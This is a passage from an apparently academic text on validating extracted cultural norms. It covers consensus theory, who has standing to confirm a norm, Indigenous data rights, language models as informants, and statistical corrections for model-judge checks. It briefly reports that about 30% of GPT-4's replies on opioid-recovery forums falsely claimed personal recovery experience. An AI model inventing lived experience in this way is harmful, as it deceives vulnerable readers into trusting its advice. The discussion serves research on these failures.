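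An informant's competence, *D*, is the probability that he or she knows the group's answer to a question. On a yes-or-no question, an informant who does not know the answer guesses, and the guess is right half the time. The chance of a right answer is therefore

D + (1 − D)/2 = (1 + D)/2

Two informants both know the answer with probability D₁·D₂, and then they always match. In every other case at least one of them is guessing, so they match half the time. The share of questions on which they match, *m*, should be

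m = D₁·D₂ + (1 − D₁·D₂)/2 = (1 + D₁·D₂)/2

which means that D₁·D₂ = 2m − 1. The researcher can count *m* without knowing any of the right answers.

One pair of informants gives only the product of two competences, but three informants make three pairs, which is enough to work out all three. Suppose the first and second informants match on 74% of the questions, the first and third on 70%, and the second and third on 65%. Then

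D₁·D₂ = 2 × .74 − 1 = .48

D₁·D₃ = 2 × .70 − 1 = .40

D₂·D₃ = 2 × .65 − 1 = .30

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives D₁² = .48 × .40 / .30 = .64, so D₁ is .8. Dividing .48 and .40 by .8 gives .6 for the second informant and .5 for the third. With more informants there are more pairs than unknowns, and because of chance variation no set of competences will fit every pair exactly, so a computer finds the set that fits best.

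### One yes against two noes

Suppose the first informant says a host should offer food again after a refusal, and the other two disagree.

| Informant | Competence | Chance of a right answer | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | .8 | .90 | Yes | 2.20 |
| Second | .6 | .80 | No | 1.39 |
| Third | .5 | .75 | No | 1.10 |

If the group's answer is yes, the first informant is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of .90 × .20 × .25 = .045. If it is no, the first is wrong and the others are right, with a probability of .10 × .80 × .75 = .060. When yes and no are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

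P(yes) = .045 / (.045 + .060) = .43

The two noes win, but only just, and a careful researcher would ask more people before deciding.

The weights in the table give the same answer. Each weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio (1 + D)/(1 − D), where the ratio is the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The noes add up to 2.49, compared with 2.20 for the yes. If the second informant's competence were .4 instead of .6, her weight would fall to 0.85 and the noes would total 1.95. The probability of yes would rise to .56, and the most knowledgeable informant would outvote the other two.

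### Does agreement indicate knowledge?

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, who answered 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge. The students' competences, estimated only from how often their answers matched, correlated at .93 with those calculated from the real answer key. The method also recovered the right answer to all but one question, which it got wrong because most students mistakenly believed that an actor called Burton had played Spartacus in the film. With just four of the students, two of whom knew little, it got 37 of the 40 right.

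Some evidence also comes from fieldwork. The anthropologist James Boster asked Aguaruna people in Peru to name varieties of manioc, a root crop, as they walked through gardens. Those who agreed most with other people also gave the most consistent answers when he retested them, as they should if they knew the plants. Romney and Weller's *Predicting informant accuracy from patterns of recall among individuals* applied an early version of the idea to data from Bernard and colleagues' experiments on communication. Bernard and colleagues accepted that it could separate more accurate informants from less accurate ones, but objected that it could not measure how accurate any of them were.

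That objection is serious for events, because the whole group can be wrong about who played Spartacus or who telephoned whom, but it has less force for norms. If nearly everyone in a group believes that people will criticize a host who doesn't offer twice, that shared belief is much of what makes the second offer a norm. Consensus is therefore better evidence about expectations than about events.

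The method does not help with the other two kinds of claim, those about what people do and those about what they think others believe. Harris's farmers in southern India might all have agreed that they fed male and female calves alike, and the method would have assigned their answer near certainty, whether or not it was true. If it were applied to Saudi men's own opinions, it would show strong approval of women working but not what the men thought other men believed.

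A tendency to say yes can also make ignorant informants look knowledgeable, because the formula assumes that people who guess choose yes and no equally often. Suppose two informants know nothing about a community's norms but each accepts 90% of the sentences on a list. They will match on 82% by chance (.9 × .9 + .1 × .1), so 2m − 1 is .64 and each appears to have a competence of .8. This is a risk with machine-extracted norms because most sound plausible. Adding norms known to be false would expose the problem, as it would with coders who accept everything. A researcher could also use a version of the method that measures agreement by covariance, which a general preference for yes does not affect.

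*Validating Cultural Models With Cultural Consensus Theory* (2023) describes how to use the theory to check an interview-based description of a culture. Researchers can turn each assumption in the description into a question and see whether respondents agree on the answer. They can also test whether the resulting consensus predicts other aspects of everyday life, which is a stronger test because the predictions can fail even when respondents agree. Both approaches would suit a list of candidate norms.

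### How many informants are enough?

A few informants are enough if they know the subject well. The table gives the minimum number that Romney and colleagues calculated for classifying at least 95% of yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence in each answer.

| Average competence | Informants needed |
|---|---|
| .5 | 23 |
| .6 | 14 |
| .7 | 9 |

These numbers are much smaller than those in an opinion poll because the method assumes that one right answer exists and is used only to identify it, not to estimate what percentage of people hold each view. Nine informants could establish that a norm exists in a group that shares it, but they could not show whether 60% or 80% of the group privately approves.

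The numbers are also minimums that hold only if the assumptions do. Romney and colleagues report that simulations gave good results even when some questions were much harder than others. Still, they advise against relying too much on the answer to any single question, because that question may not belong with the rest. For example, if a question about funerals is mixed in with forty about table manners, informants who know all about table manners might be guessing about funerals.

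### One group or several?

The assumption that everyone shares the same answers is the most doubtful one for a label such as "Indian", but researchers can test it. They make a table of how often each pair of informants agrees, corrected for guessing, and calculate its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement a single underlying pattern explains. If all the informants share one set of answers, differences in competence should explain most of the agreement, so the first eigenvalue should be several times the second and the rest should be small. Every informant's estimated competence should also be positive. In the general knowledge test, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about five to one.

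The test can show that a supposedly shared belief is not shared. In a town in Guatemala, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. The first pattern in their answers explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%, and average competence was .82. Twenty-three people also sorted the diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, a distinction that many writers had treated as a common cultural belief in Latin America. The first two patterns in these answers explained 23% and 20% of the variation, and 11 people had negative scores on the first. The 12 people with positive scores, analysed separately, did not show a single pattern either. Romney and colleagues concluded that these informants had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies. The same result for a candidate norm would suggest that it was invented or belonged to another group.

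A group that divides into two can be harder to spot. Suppose 20 informants come from two communities, ten from each, and all know their own community's norms perfectly. If the communities give opposite answers to half the questions, informants from different communities match no more often than chance would predict. The first two eigenvalues are then equal, so the researcher can see that something is wrong.

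Suppose that 14 informants come from one community and six from another, and that the communities differ on one question in five. Informants from different communities match on 80% of the questions, so the first eigenvalue is more than five times the second and every competence is positive. The data pass the test about as well as the general knowledge data did. But the method treats the smaller community's different norms as ignorance. It estimates competences of about .98 for the 14 and .74 for the six, even though all 20 know their own community's norms equally well. On every disputed question, it reports the larger community's answer with near certainty.

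A researcher can find this split by looking at the second pattern, where the two communities have opposite signs, or by checking whether the informants with lower competence tend to disagree with the rest on the same questions. Recording informants' region, religion, class and age makes this easier. A researcher cannot use the calculation to decide whether the majority should speak for the others.

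Some newer models allow several sets of right answers. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) extends the continuous response model, which assigns each respondent to one of several groups, each with its own consensus, and estimates the respondent's competence within that group. The extended model, infinite deep latent construct cultural consensus theory, does not require the number of groups to be specified in advance, and it uses numerical representations of words and images to predict a group's answers to new questions.

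In *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024), Gürkan and Suchow applied a simpler version, infinite cultural consensus theory, to a survey in which 2,105 American adults answered 62 questions about artificial intelligence. The model divided the respondents into four groups of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. One of the smaller groups was consistently more positive than the others, and another was consistently more negative.

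Averaging the whole sample would have hidden these differences, and assuming a single consensus would have favoured the group of 1,217. But the survey asked for opinions, and people with similar opinions about AI do not necessarily expect anything of one another. The model also places each person in only one group, whereas a woman in Lucknow might follow one set of norms with her family and another at the office. A cluster in the data is a good reason to look for a group with its own norms, but the researcher still has to find out who its members are.

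### Language models as informants

The method estimates competence without an answer key, so it seems able to measure how well a language model knows a culture. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used it to compare ten models with World Values Survey respondents in ten countries. Five countries had little ethnic diversity (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands), and five had more (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States). The 146 questions covered 12 subjects, from religion to trust in other people.

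All ten models were old by the time the paper appeared. OpenAI released the most recent, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, and the others included GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3, Phi-3 and several Qwen models. The results are weak evidence about the knowledge in current models, though the difficulties with treating models as informants remain.

Each model answered every question under six different prompts, which produced 60 sets of answers per country. Pothugunta and Lalor first analysed these together with the people's answers to estimate each model's competence. They then analysed the models and the people separately, to compare the two groups' consensus answers and how strongly each group agreed among themselves. They describe three patterns of failure.

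| Pattern | Subjects | Questions with the same consensus answer | Agreement among models, compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus inflation | Corruption, religious values | 80–100% | Stronger |
| Consensus gap | Well-being, in the less diverse countries | 36% | Weaker |
| Heterogeneity gap | Science and technology, economic values | 28–48% | Stronger |

In consensus inflation, the models give the same answers as people but agree on them more than people do, so their answers underrepresent human disagreement. In a heterogeneity gap, the models agree closely with one another on answers that differ from people's. The heterogeneity gap is the most dangerous pattern when checking norms, because several models could approve the same misreading and their agreement would look like evidence that it was correct.

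Prosperity may be a simpler explanation for the consensus gap. The sample questions on well-being ask how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, income or shelter in the past year. If most people in Germany and Japan answer "never", their agreement probably reflects prosperity rather than a shared culture. Such questions have no culturally right answer, so they do not meet the method's first assumption.

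The comparison also favours the models, because in most prompts they had to predict how "someone from" the country would answer, while people answered for themselves. Strimling and colleagues' study of American norms had the same weakness. Here the difference in task may also explain part of the inflation, since models that each predict the typical answer will tend to agree more than people who answer for themselves.

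Some models had higher average competence than people on several subjects, including ethical values and security. People scored higher on others, including migration, trust, and social norms and stereotypes. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that higher competence here means answers closer to the majority's and should not be taken as better cultural knowledge. The same caution applies to the models' success in the American study. A member of a minority may know the majority's norms and still answer according to her own.

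Their score also ignores whether a respondent's agreement with the main pattern is positive or negative, so someone who consistently opposes the majority could receive the same score as someone who consistently agrees with it. Romney and colleagues treat negative scores as an indication that the informants do not share one culture.

Model answers also violate the assumption of independence, because six prompts to one model are not equivalent to six informants, and different models make many of the same errors. Including model answers does little harm to the estimated consensus when a survey has more than a thousand human respondents in a country. But if a project with nine informants in Lucknow added 60 sets of model answers to the same analysis, the models would largely determine the consensus, and informants who disagreed with them would appear incompetent. The project could avoid this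 by estimating the consensus from the nine people first and then comparing the models' answers with it.

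## Who has standing to confirm a norm?

A project that interviews nine people in Lucknow has to consider more than their knowledge when choosing them. Residents may ask why a student's answers should represent the city, or who gave the researchers permission to publish what they heard. Both questions concern standing, the entitlement to confirm, correct or refuse a statement of a group's norms.

### Four grounds that come apart

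People can have standing to confirm a norm because they know it, because it binds them, because the group has authorised them to speak, or because they hold rights over knowledge about the group. A respected grandmother in Lucknow might have standing on all four grounds. Others, such as the invented people below, have it on only some.

A woman who moved from Lucknow to Toronto twenty years ago remembers how often her mother offered food to guests. She knows the norm as it was when she left, but it no longer binds her. Her neighbours in Canada don't expect a second offer, and nobody in Lucknow will gossip if she forgets one. If hosts in Lucknow have since become more relaxed, she may be slow to hear of it.

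An eight-year-old boy in Lucknow is scolded for reaching for the sweets before the guests have taken any. The norm binds him and he can describe the scolding, but he may not know why guests refuse the first time, and nobody would accept him as a spokesman.

The elderly head of a neighbourhood association may have the authority to speak for the residents. But if his daughters-in-law do the cooking and serving, the rule about second offers requires little of him, and he may not know how often younger households skip it.

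A historian in Leipzig who has spent her career studying north Indian hospitality may know more than any resident of Lucknow about how customs vary between families, religions and decades. But people in Lucknow don't expect her to serve food there and haven't asked her to speak for them.

| | Knows the norm | The norm binds them | Can speak for the group | Has rights over the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
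| Emigrant | As it was when she left | Only on visits | No | Perhaps |
| Child | In part | Yes | No | Yes, as a member |
| Elder | Yes, at least the official version | In part | Yes | Yes, and may exercise them for others |
| Scholar | Yes | No | No | No |

Which ground matters depends on the question. Knowledge matters most for whether a norm exists, but a norm consists partly of what members expect of one another, so the people it binds can describe part of it by stating their own expectations. A host who says she would expect criticism for forgetting the second offer is describing a small part of the norm itself, whereas the historian can only report that hosts expect this.

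Authority and rights matter more in deciding whether to publish the norm. Table manners in Lucknow are public, so probably nobody could object to a book about them. An initiation rite or a mourning song may be different, because some groups let only certain members tell or hear the details.

### Confirming a norm without endorsing it

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Authority of Law* (1979), imagines an Orthodox Jew who knows little about rabbinical law and asks a Catholic friend, an expert in it, what he should do. When the friend answers, both understand that the friend is explaining what the law requires, without accepting the law himself or recommending it.

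Members of a group can also confirm a norm that they reject. A daughter-in-law in Lucknow may know that people expect her to cook for every visitor, and she may think this is unfair. If a form offers her only "correct" and "incorrect", she has to deny a real norm or appear to approve of it.

*Follow the Rules (or Not)* provides a real example from health forums for people recovering from opioid use. The researchers' list of norms includes both using the community's own vocabulary and combating stigma. Members sometimes call one another "addicts", often as a joke, but the US National Institute on Drug Abuse advises against the word because it is stigmatising. About 80% of GPT-4's replies to members' posts followed the vocabulary norm. The experts who reviewed the replies objected to words such as "addicts", which can be acceptable between people who share an experience but insulting from anyone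 else.

An annotator who confirms that members call one another "addicts" is not recommending the word to doctors or chatbots. The norm as worded also leaves out who may use the word. Fung and colleagues write that their extracted norms are not meant to form a universally binding ethical system, but someone who downloads a list may never read that warning. It would be safer to record with each norm whether people only confirmed it or also approved of it.

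### Who did the confirming

Most published checks base a judge's standing on knowledge of the norms. The projects below differ in what they accepted as evidence of that knowledge and in whether the judges had lived under the norms.

| Work | Who judged | What qualified them | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues | Online crowd workers | Fluency in the language of the conversation; for comparisons, "basic familiarity with both cultures" | Knowledge, possibly second-hand |
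| Pujari and Goldwasser | Three graduate students | Birth and upbringing in mainland China | Knowledge from living under the norms |
| Dey and colleagues | Two students per country | Birth and upbringing in the country | Knowledge from living under the norms |
| *JuICE* | 44 native speakers | At least half their life in the country; proficiency in its language and in English | Knowledge from living under the norms |
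| Ochieng and colleagues | 19 "culture representatives" | Identifying with the community, having lived in its region and using its language | Knowledge, and norms that probably still bind them |
| *Follow the Rules (or Not)* | Two graduate students and an expert | Research experience with substance use | Scholarly knowledge |

Fung and colleagues assigned ten workers to each example, all of whom had passed a test on the instructions. The conversations in *Outsourced* were in English, so the fluency requirement did not ensure that a worker knew anything about India, and workers could have gained a basic familiarity from films.

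Pujari and Goldwasser found annotators through an exchange in their laboratory, where researchers trade equal hours of work on one another's projects. This helps explain why so many judges of norms are graduate students. If the three annotators were studying at Purdue University in Indiana, where Pujari and Goldwasser work, they were also emigrants, at least temporarily. Two non-Chinese colleagues kept the records and moderated the sessions where the group agreed on broader headings for the norms.

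Being born and raised in a country is stronger evidence of knowing its norms, but it doesn't show which part of the country someone knows. Dey and colleagues had two students judge the norms of South Africa, which has twelve official languages. The residence rule in *JuICE* also admits a 60-year-old who emigrated at 31, although she may not have seen everyday life in the country for decades. The requirement to know English probably excluded many Bangladeshis, especially those with less schooling.

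Ochieng and colleagues recruited the 19 "culture representatives" through local collaborators, professional contacts and community networks, although the term suggests that communities chose their own spokespeople. All were between 18 and 44, so few communities would have counted them as elders. Ochieng and colleagues acknowledge that the 19 do not represent the full range of views, which may vary by age, religion and class, and between town and country.

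The procedure allowed for disagreement. Each community's representatives met three times, and in the second meeting they discussed stories on which their individual judgments had differed. They could explain their reasons, which a majority vote would have hidden, and then keep or change their interpretations.

The researchers who studied the opioid forums had no contact with members, but they started with 42 rules posted on the forums and derived norms from them, such as respecting anonymity and not promoting a clinic. A posted rule has the authority of whoever runs the forum, although members may ignore it.

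In all six projects, the researchers chose the judges without the communities having a say. This is reasonable for many questions. Someone can report that a dessert is unfamiliar in South Korea, for example, without being authorized to speak for the country. But when a paper reports that native speakers validated its norms, readers may wrongly conclude that the group approved the list.

### Does one have to be a member?

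In *Insiders and Outsiders* (1972), the sociologist Robert Merton responded to a claim then prominent in American universities, that only Black scholars could properly understand Black history and society. He distinguished a strong version of the claim, that insiders have a monopoly on knowledge of their group, from a weaker one, that they have better access to it.

Merton's main argument against the monopoly was that everyone belongs to many groups at once. If only Black scholars can understand Black people, then only Black women can understand Black women, only young Black women can understand young Black women, and so on until people can study only themselves. The argument also applies to annotators. An engineer from Chennai is an insider to India but may be almost as much of an outsider in a Lucknow kitchen as someone from Leipzig.

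The anthropologist Kirin Narayan grew up in Bombay with an Indian father and a German-American mother. In *How Native Is a "Native" Anthropologist?* (1993), she similarly argued that an anthropologist's education, class and gender can separate her from the people she studies, even when they share ancestry. The same anthropologist may be a relative in one conversation and a visiting academic in the next. Narayan was responding to colleagues' tendency to treat "native" anthropologists as a fixed type who could speak for their people.

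These arguments weaken the case for using nationality as a qualification, but they don't show that everyone is equally well placed to confirm a norm. Merton's argument is effective against the claim that only insiders have access to this knowledge, but it mostly doesn't undermine the claim that they have better access. Xichangana readers knew that wearing a hat to a hospital consultation is disrespectful, and someone who had never lived among them would have had to learn it from them. A project could follow both authors by recording each person's connection to the norm being checked. For the second offer of food, it would help to know whether an annotator has received guests in Lucknow, in what kind of household and how recently.

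### What members stop noticing

Outsiders also have some advantages. The sociologist Georg Simmel argued in *The Stranger* (1908) that someone who lives among a group without being committed to its customs can see them more objectively. He added that people often tell a stranger things they keep from those close to them. A woman in Lucknow may speak more freely about her in-laws to an interviewer from another city than to one who knows them.

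Members can also follow a norm for so long that they no longer see it as one. Harold Garfinkel, another sociologist, showed this by asking his students to act like lodgers in their own homes, being polite, formal and careful not to presume (*Studies in Ethnomethodology*, 1967). Many of the families were bewildered or angry. When one student asked permission to take a snack from the refrigerator, the mother asked what was wrong, since the student had been taking snacks for years without asking.

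Outsiders, including models, can raise questions or suspicions about things that members of a culture overlook, but members still have to say whether the outsiders are right. Hardly anyone would list "do not ask your mother before opening the refrigerator" among the norms of an American family, though a foreign lodger might work it out within a week. Similarly, the models in *JuICE* marked errors that two local readers had overlooked but accepted as errors on review.

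### Leaders and dissenters

Community members may give different answers because they have different interests. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin recalls that in the 1980s France quietly allowed immigrant men to bring more than one wife. When reporters interviewed the wives, many described polygamy as barely tolerable in their countries of origin and unbearable in a small French flat. Okin argues that governments which consult a minority's established leaders, mostly older men, can mistake the leaders' interests for the group's. She wants young women in particular to take part in these consultations, because older women often help to enforce the rules.

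The wives did not deny that the norm existed. If a researcher had shown them the sentence "men may marry more than one wife", they would probably have confirmed it. A list that recorded only their confirmation would have made a contested practice look like a shared one.

Lila Abu-Lughod, an anthropologist who worked with Bedouin families in Egypt, argued in *Writing Against Culture* (1991) that generalisations make a group look uniform, coherent and unchanging. She proposed describing how one man and his three wives, whom she had known for years, lived with polygyny and argued about it, rather than writing that a people "are polygynous". Her objection is hard to reconcile with any list of norms, though a list could at least link each norm to a few accounts from people who disagree about it.

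In *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998), the philosopher Uma Narayan explains how a contested practice can come to stand for a culture. She describes how people with power label some changes as harmless and others as a betrayal of tradition. Her example is Sierra Leone, where many communities gave up most of the long training and ceremony that once accompanied female genital cutting, because families no longer had the time or money. The cutting itself continued in the name of preserving tradition. An informant who calls it traditional leaves out that people chose which parts to keep.

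Narayan also describes how opponents dismiss feminists in countries such as India as "Westernised", which suggests that a woman who objects to a practice no longer counts as a member of her culture. Part of this problem is what Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) calls *testimonial injustice*, in which a listener gives someone's word too little credit because of a prejudice about the kind of person she is. Fricker's best-known example is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which disbelieves a Black defendant despite the evidence. She adds that prejudice can keep a person from being asked at all.

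Researchers who validate a norm by interviewing only heads of households exclude daughters-in-law from the start. If they do interview a daughter-in-law and she disagrees with everyone else, consensus analysis may lead them to treat her answers as ignorance.

Listening to dissenters does not settle who should speak for them. The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri objected that Okin wrote from the viewpoint of a dominant Western culture and gave minority women little voice in the argument. An outsider who decides that the dissenters represent the real culture has also chosen a spokesperson. Recording who confirmed a norm, who objected and what each of them said avoids that choice, but it makes the list longer.

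### When people refuse

Some people know the answer and decline to give it. Audra Simpson, an anthropologist and Kahnawà:ke Mohawk, interviewed members of her own community near Montreal about who belongs to it. The question was painful because for decades Canadian law had taken Indian status away from women who married men without that status. In *On Ethnographic Refusal* (2007), Simpson recalls a man who kept saying that "no one seems to know" what would happen about membership. She knew his situation, as did everyone else. She took his answer as a limit, did not press him, and left some of what she had learned out of her writing.

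Outsiders had long used accounts of Mohawk life to decide who was authentically Mohawk and what they could claim, so silence protected people. It also expressed the view that the community should decide who was a member. A coder working from the transcript would probably have recorded that the man didn't know.

A person who refuses to take part protects only what they would have said, so groups have sought collective rights. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles complement the earlier FAIR principles, which encourage researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable but do not address who should benefit or decide.

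| Principle | What it would require of a database of norms |
|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The people described gain something from it, such as better care in clinics |
| Authority to control | Their own institutions can inspect, correct, restrict and withdraw entries |
| Responsibility | The researchers explain how they use the data, and support the people's own skills, languages and ways of seeing the world |
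| Ethics | The people's own values count in judging harm, and each entry records its origin, purpose and limits on later use |

In *CCBENCH*, for example, a model rewrote some norms from health profiles as expectations about AI. Under the CARE principles, permission to use a profile to help nurses understand Māori patients would not automatically cover using it to test chatbots. Māori institutions would also have a say in whether the rewritten norms were accurate and whether they should exist.

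Local Contexts, an organisation that works with Indigenous communities, already offers labels that a community can attach to a record, for instance to indicate that only women should have access or that the material belongs to a particular season. Withdrawing a record is harder, because researchers can quickly delete it from a database but cannot easily remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

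Letting a community's institutions withdraw entries also conflicts with Okin's argument, because its leaders could remove the ones that record dissent. The CARE principles give authority to Indigenous peoples but do not specify who within a people should exercise it. One option is for the community to control restricted knowledge, such as the words of a ceremony, while individuals remain free to describe their own lives. Many cases would fall between the two, including Simpson's interviews, where one man's account of his life was also evidence in a dispute that concerned everyone.

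### Models that play the informant

Researchers who cannot find willing informants can prompt a model to answer as a member of the group. One danger is that the model will invent personal experience. Members of the opioid forums value replies from people who have been through recovery, and about 30% of GPT-4's replies falsely claimed that experience. One began, "I have been through the process of quitting subs", meaning Suboxone, a medicine for opioid dependence. The experts worried that readers would trust advice from someone who seemed to share their situation.

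In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whose answers resemble those of a model used in place of human participants. They prompted four models to speak as members of 16 groups in the United States, defined by race, gender, age or disability, and collected 100 answers to each question. They also recruited 3,200 people, some to answer as members of their own group and others to imitate a group they did not belong to.

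One question was what it is like to belong to the group in America today. Six measures of similarity and four models gave 24 comparisons for each group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which is how a sighted person might imagine the answer.

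Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because people writing online rarely identify their own group, and text that does name a group may well come from outsiders. White Americans, for example, seldom mention being White, but others mention it when writing about them. The same probably applies to norms. A family in Lucknow has little reason to write "Indian hosts offer food twice", but the author of a guidebook for foreigners does.

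The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually covered only three of the five possible positions in 100 answers. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's output did not fix this, because the text turned into nonsense before its meaning became as varied as people's. When the questions are about norms, the missing answers could easily be those of people who object to the norm, such as a daughter-in-law, or of families that do things differently.

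These models were from 2023, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. Wang and colleagues expect the problems to persist in models trained mainly to predict online text, but make no claim about models trained in other ways. In narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, the answers differed little between groups, so they did not find that the models sounded more like outsiders than like members.

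Better models would not remove every objection to replacing human participants. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 16 proposals for doing so, 13 from research papers and three from companies. Fourteen mentioned speed, eight mentioned cost, eight mentioned the diversity of the data, and six mentioned protecting people from harm. Agnew and colleagues accept that technical progress may overcome problems such as false statements and missing minority views. Their deeper objection is that participants have powers a simulation lacks, such as withholding data, leaving a study, complaining, or reporting an unethical project to a regulator or a newspaper.

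An accurate simulation of Simpson's interviewee might produce the words "no one seems to know", but they would not be a person's refusal to answer, and a researcher could rerun the prompt until it produced an answer. Of the four grounds of standing, a model can have at most the first, knowledge of the norm. The norm does not bind it, the group has not authorised it, and it holds no rights over what the group knows.

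The case for simulated informants is therefore strongest for work that needs only knowledge. Models have predicted Americans' average ratings of everyday behaviour very accurately. They also cost far less than people, about a thirtieth of the price of crowd workers according to one proposal in Agnew and colleagues' review. The lower price helps small research groups, and using a model can mean fewer requests to small communities whose members may be tired of them. Models can also help protect people from harm. For example, a project on how families talk about suicide could use a model to find badly worded questions before putting them to anyone bereaved.

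Wang and colleagues also think substitutes can be acceptable when they supplement people, as in a pilot study. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) likewise supports using models as simulators that complement participants. Wang and colleagues found that describing invented individuals to a model, with details such as pets and favourite meals, produced at least as wide a range of answers as using labels such as race and gender. Agnew and colleagues add that some communities may be glad to hand over part of the work, and that researchers should ask them. A project in Lucknow could try out its questions on simulated hosts, rewrite the confusing ones, and discard the simulated answers before the first interview.

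## How can thousands of norms be validated with limited informant time?

Suppose a project has extracted 20,000 candidate norms about households in Lucknow and can pay for 200 hours of informants' time. An informant might need three minutes to answer a few specific questions about each norm, so 200 hours is enough for 4,000 judgments. If three informants judge each norm, those judgments cover 1,333 norms, or about one in fifteen. Judging the whole list this way would take 3,000 hours.

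*CommunityBench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots represent online communities, paid three annotators about $15 an hour. At that rate, the 200 hours would cost $3,000 and a full review $45,000. Those annotators worked from a written profile of each community and were told to set aside their own views, so the rate reflects the price of careful reading and isn't a guide to what local knowledge would cost.

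The project therefore has to learn about the whole list from a small part of it. Here is one way to divide the hours among 20 informants.

| Task | Hours | What the hours buy |
|---|---|---|
| Listing norms from memory and choosing categories | 40 | Two hours per informant |
| Training | 20 | One hour per informant |
| Judging a random sample | 90 | Three judgments on each of 600 norms |
| Extra judging where models are weak | 30 | Three judgments on each of 200 norms |
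| Discussing disagreements | 20 | One hour per informant |

There is little time for discussion. Ochieng and colleagues held three two-hour group sessions with each of five communities. If all 19 representatives attended their community's sessions, the discussions alone took 114 person-hours.

### Removing duplicates and unsupported norms

A program can quickly group repeated norms, but it will also group some that differ. *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of spotting duplicate images in a collection of pictures of Southeast Asia. People checked the 50 pairs that each method ranked as most alike. The best method was correct for about 59% of its pairs, and the faster one that the researchers chose was correct for about 49%.

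It is safer to group similar norms than to delete them, and to keep every source, as Liang and colleagues did when they merged equivalent norms. "Offer food again after a refusal" and "offer food once and accept a refusal" use nearly the same words, but a program that deleted one of them would erase a difference between two groups of families.

Grouping also lets one human decision cover many descriptions. Pujari and Goldwasser had annotators look through clusters of model-written descriptions and pick five to ten that belonged together under a heading. A program added similar descriptions, the annotators marked five to ten good and bad examples of the additions, and the program sorted again. This produced 35 headings that covered 64% of 67,000 descriptions. Annotators rated the additions' fit with their headings at 4.11 out of 5 on average. These ratings don't measure whether the descriptions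 are true, and the other 36% probably included many of the less common norms.

Suppose grouping leaves 15,000 distinct norms in the Lucknow project, and a model check accepts 12,000 of them (80%) as supported. The project should set the other 3,000 aside for now without deleting them, because some will be real norms.

### Sampling the rejected norms too

Informants should judge norms that a computer has picked at random, since people who choose examples by hand tend to choose clear or interesting ones. If informants confirm 82 of 100 accepted norms, the best estimate for all 12,000 is 82%, but another 100 would have given a slightly different figure. A standard formula for the 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

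(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *p* is the share confirmed, *n* the number of norms judged and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = .82 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from about 73% to 88%, or from 8,800 to 10,600 of the 12,000 norms. Judging 400 norms would narrow it to between 78% and 85%. The length of the list hardly matters, so 400 norms would be about as informative for a list of 200,000.

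A sample of accepted norms reveals nothing about what the check threw away. The budget allows for 600 norms in the random sample, which could be 400 accepted ones and 200 rejected ones. If informants confirm 82% of the first group and 33% of the second, the estimate for the whole list weights each group by its share of the list:

0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.33 = 0.72

The interval for this figure is about 69% to 75%. The 33% also means that the check rejected about 1,000 norms that informants would have confirmed, so the rejected norms are worth reviewing again.

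These intervals account only for random sampling error. If all 20 informants were students from one neighbourhood, having them judge more norms would give a more precise estimate of what those students think, not of what the wider community thinks. The project also has to decide whether to combine the three answers to each norm by a vote or by giving more weight to informants who seem to know more.

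### Correcting the acceptance rate

Many projects report only the share of items that a model accepts. Researchers can correct this figure if they know two error rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of right norms that the check accepts, and *specificity* is the share of wrong norms that it rejects. The accepted norms are the right ones that passed plus the wrong ones that got through:

accepted = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

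Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt it to model judges. Pujari and Goldwasser's multi-agent check had a sensitivity of .91 and a specificity of .49 for whether a description was relevant to a conversation. If the check in Lucknow had the same rates for whether a norm is right, an acceptance rate of 80% would mean

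(.80 + .49 − 1) / (.91 + .49 − 1) = .29 / .40 = 72.5%

The correction works badly for a weak check. Self-verification in the same study had a sensitivity of .73 and a specificity of about .33, so the denominator is only .06. Increasing the acceptance rate from 72% to 73% would then raise the corrected rate from 83% to 100%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same warning and advises researchers to report both error rates with their intervals.

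The intervals can be wide. If the specificity of .49 was estimated from only 50 wrong norms, the true specificity could plausibly be from .36 to .62, and the corrected rate from 59% to 79%.

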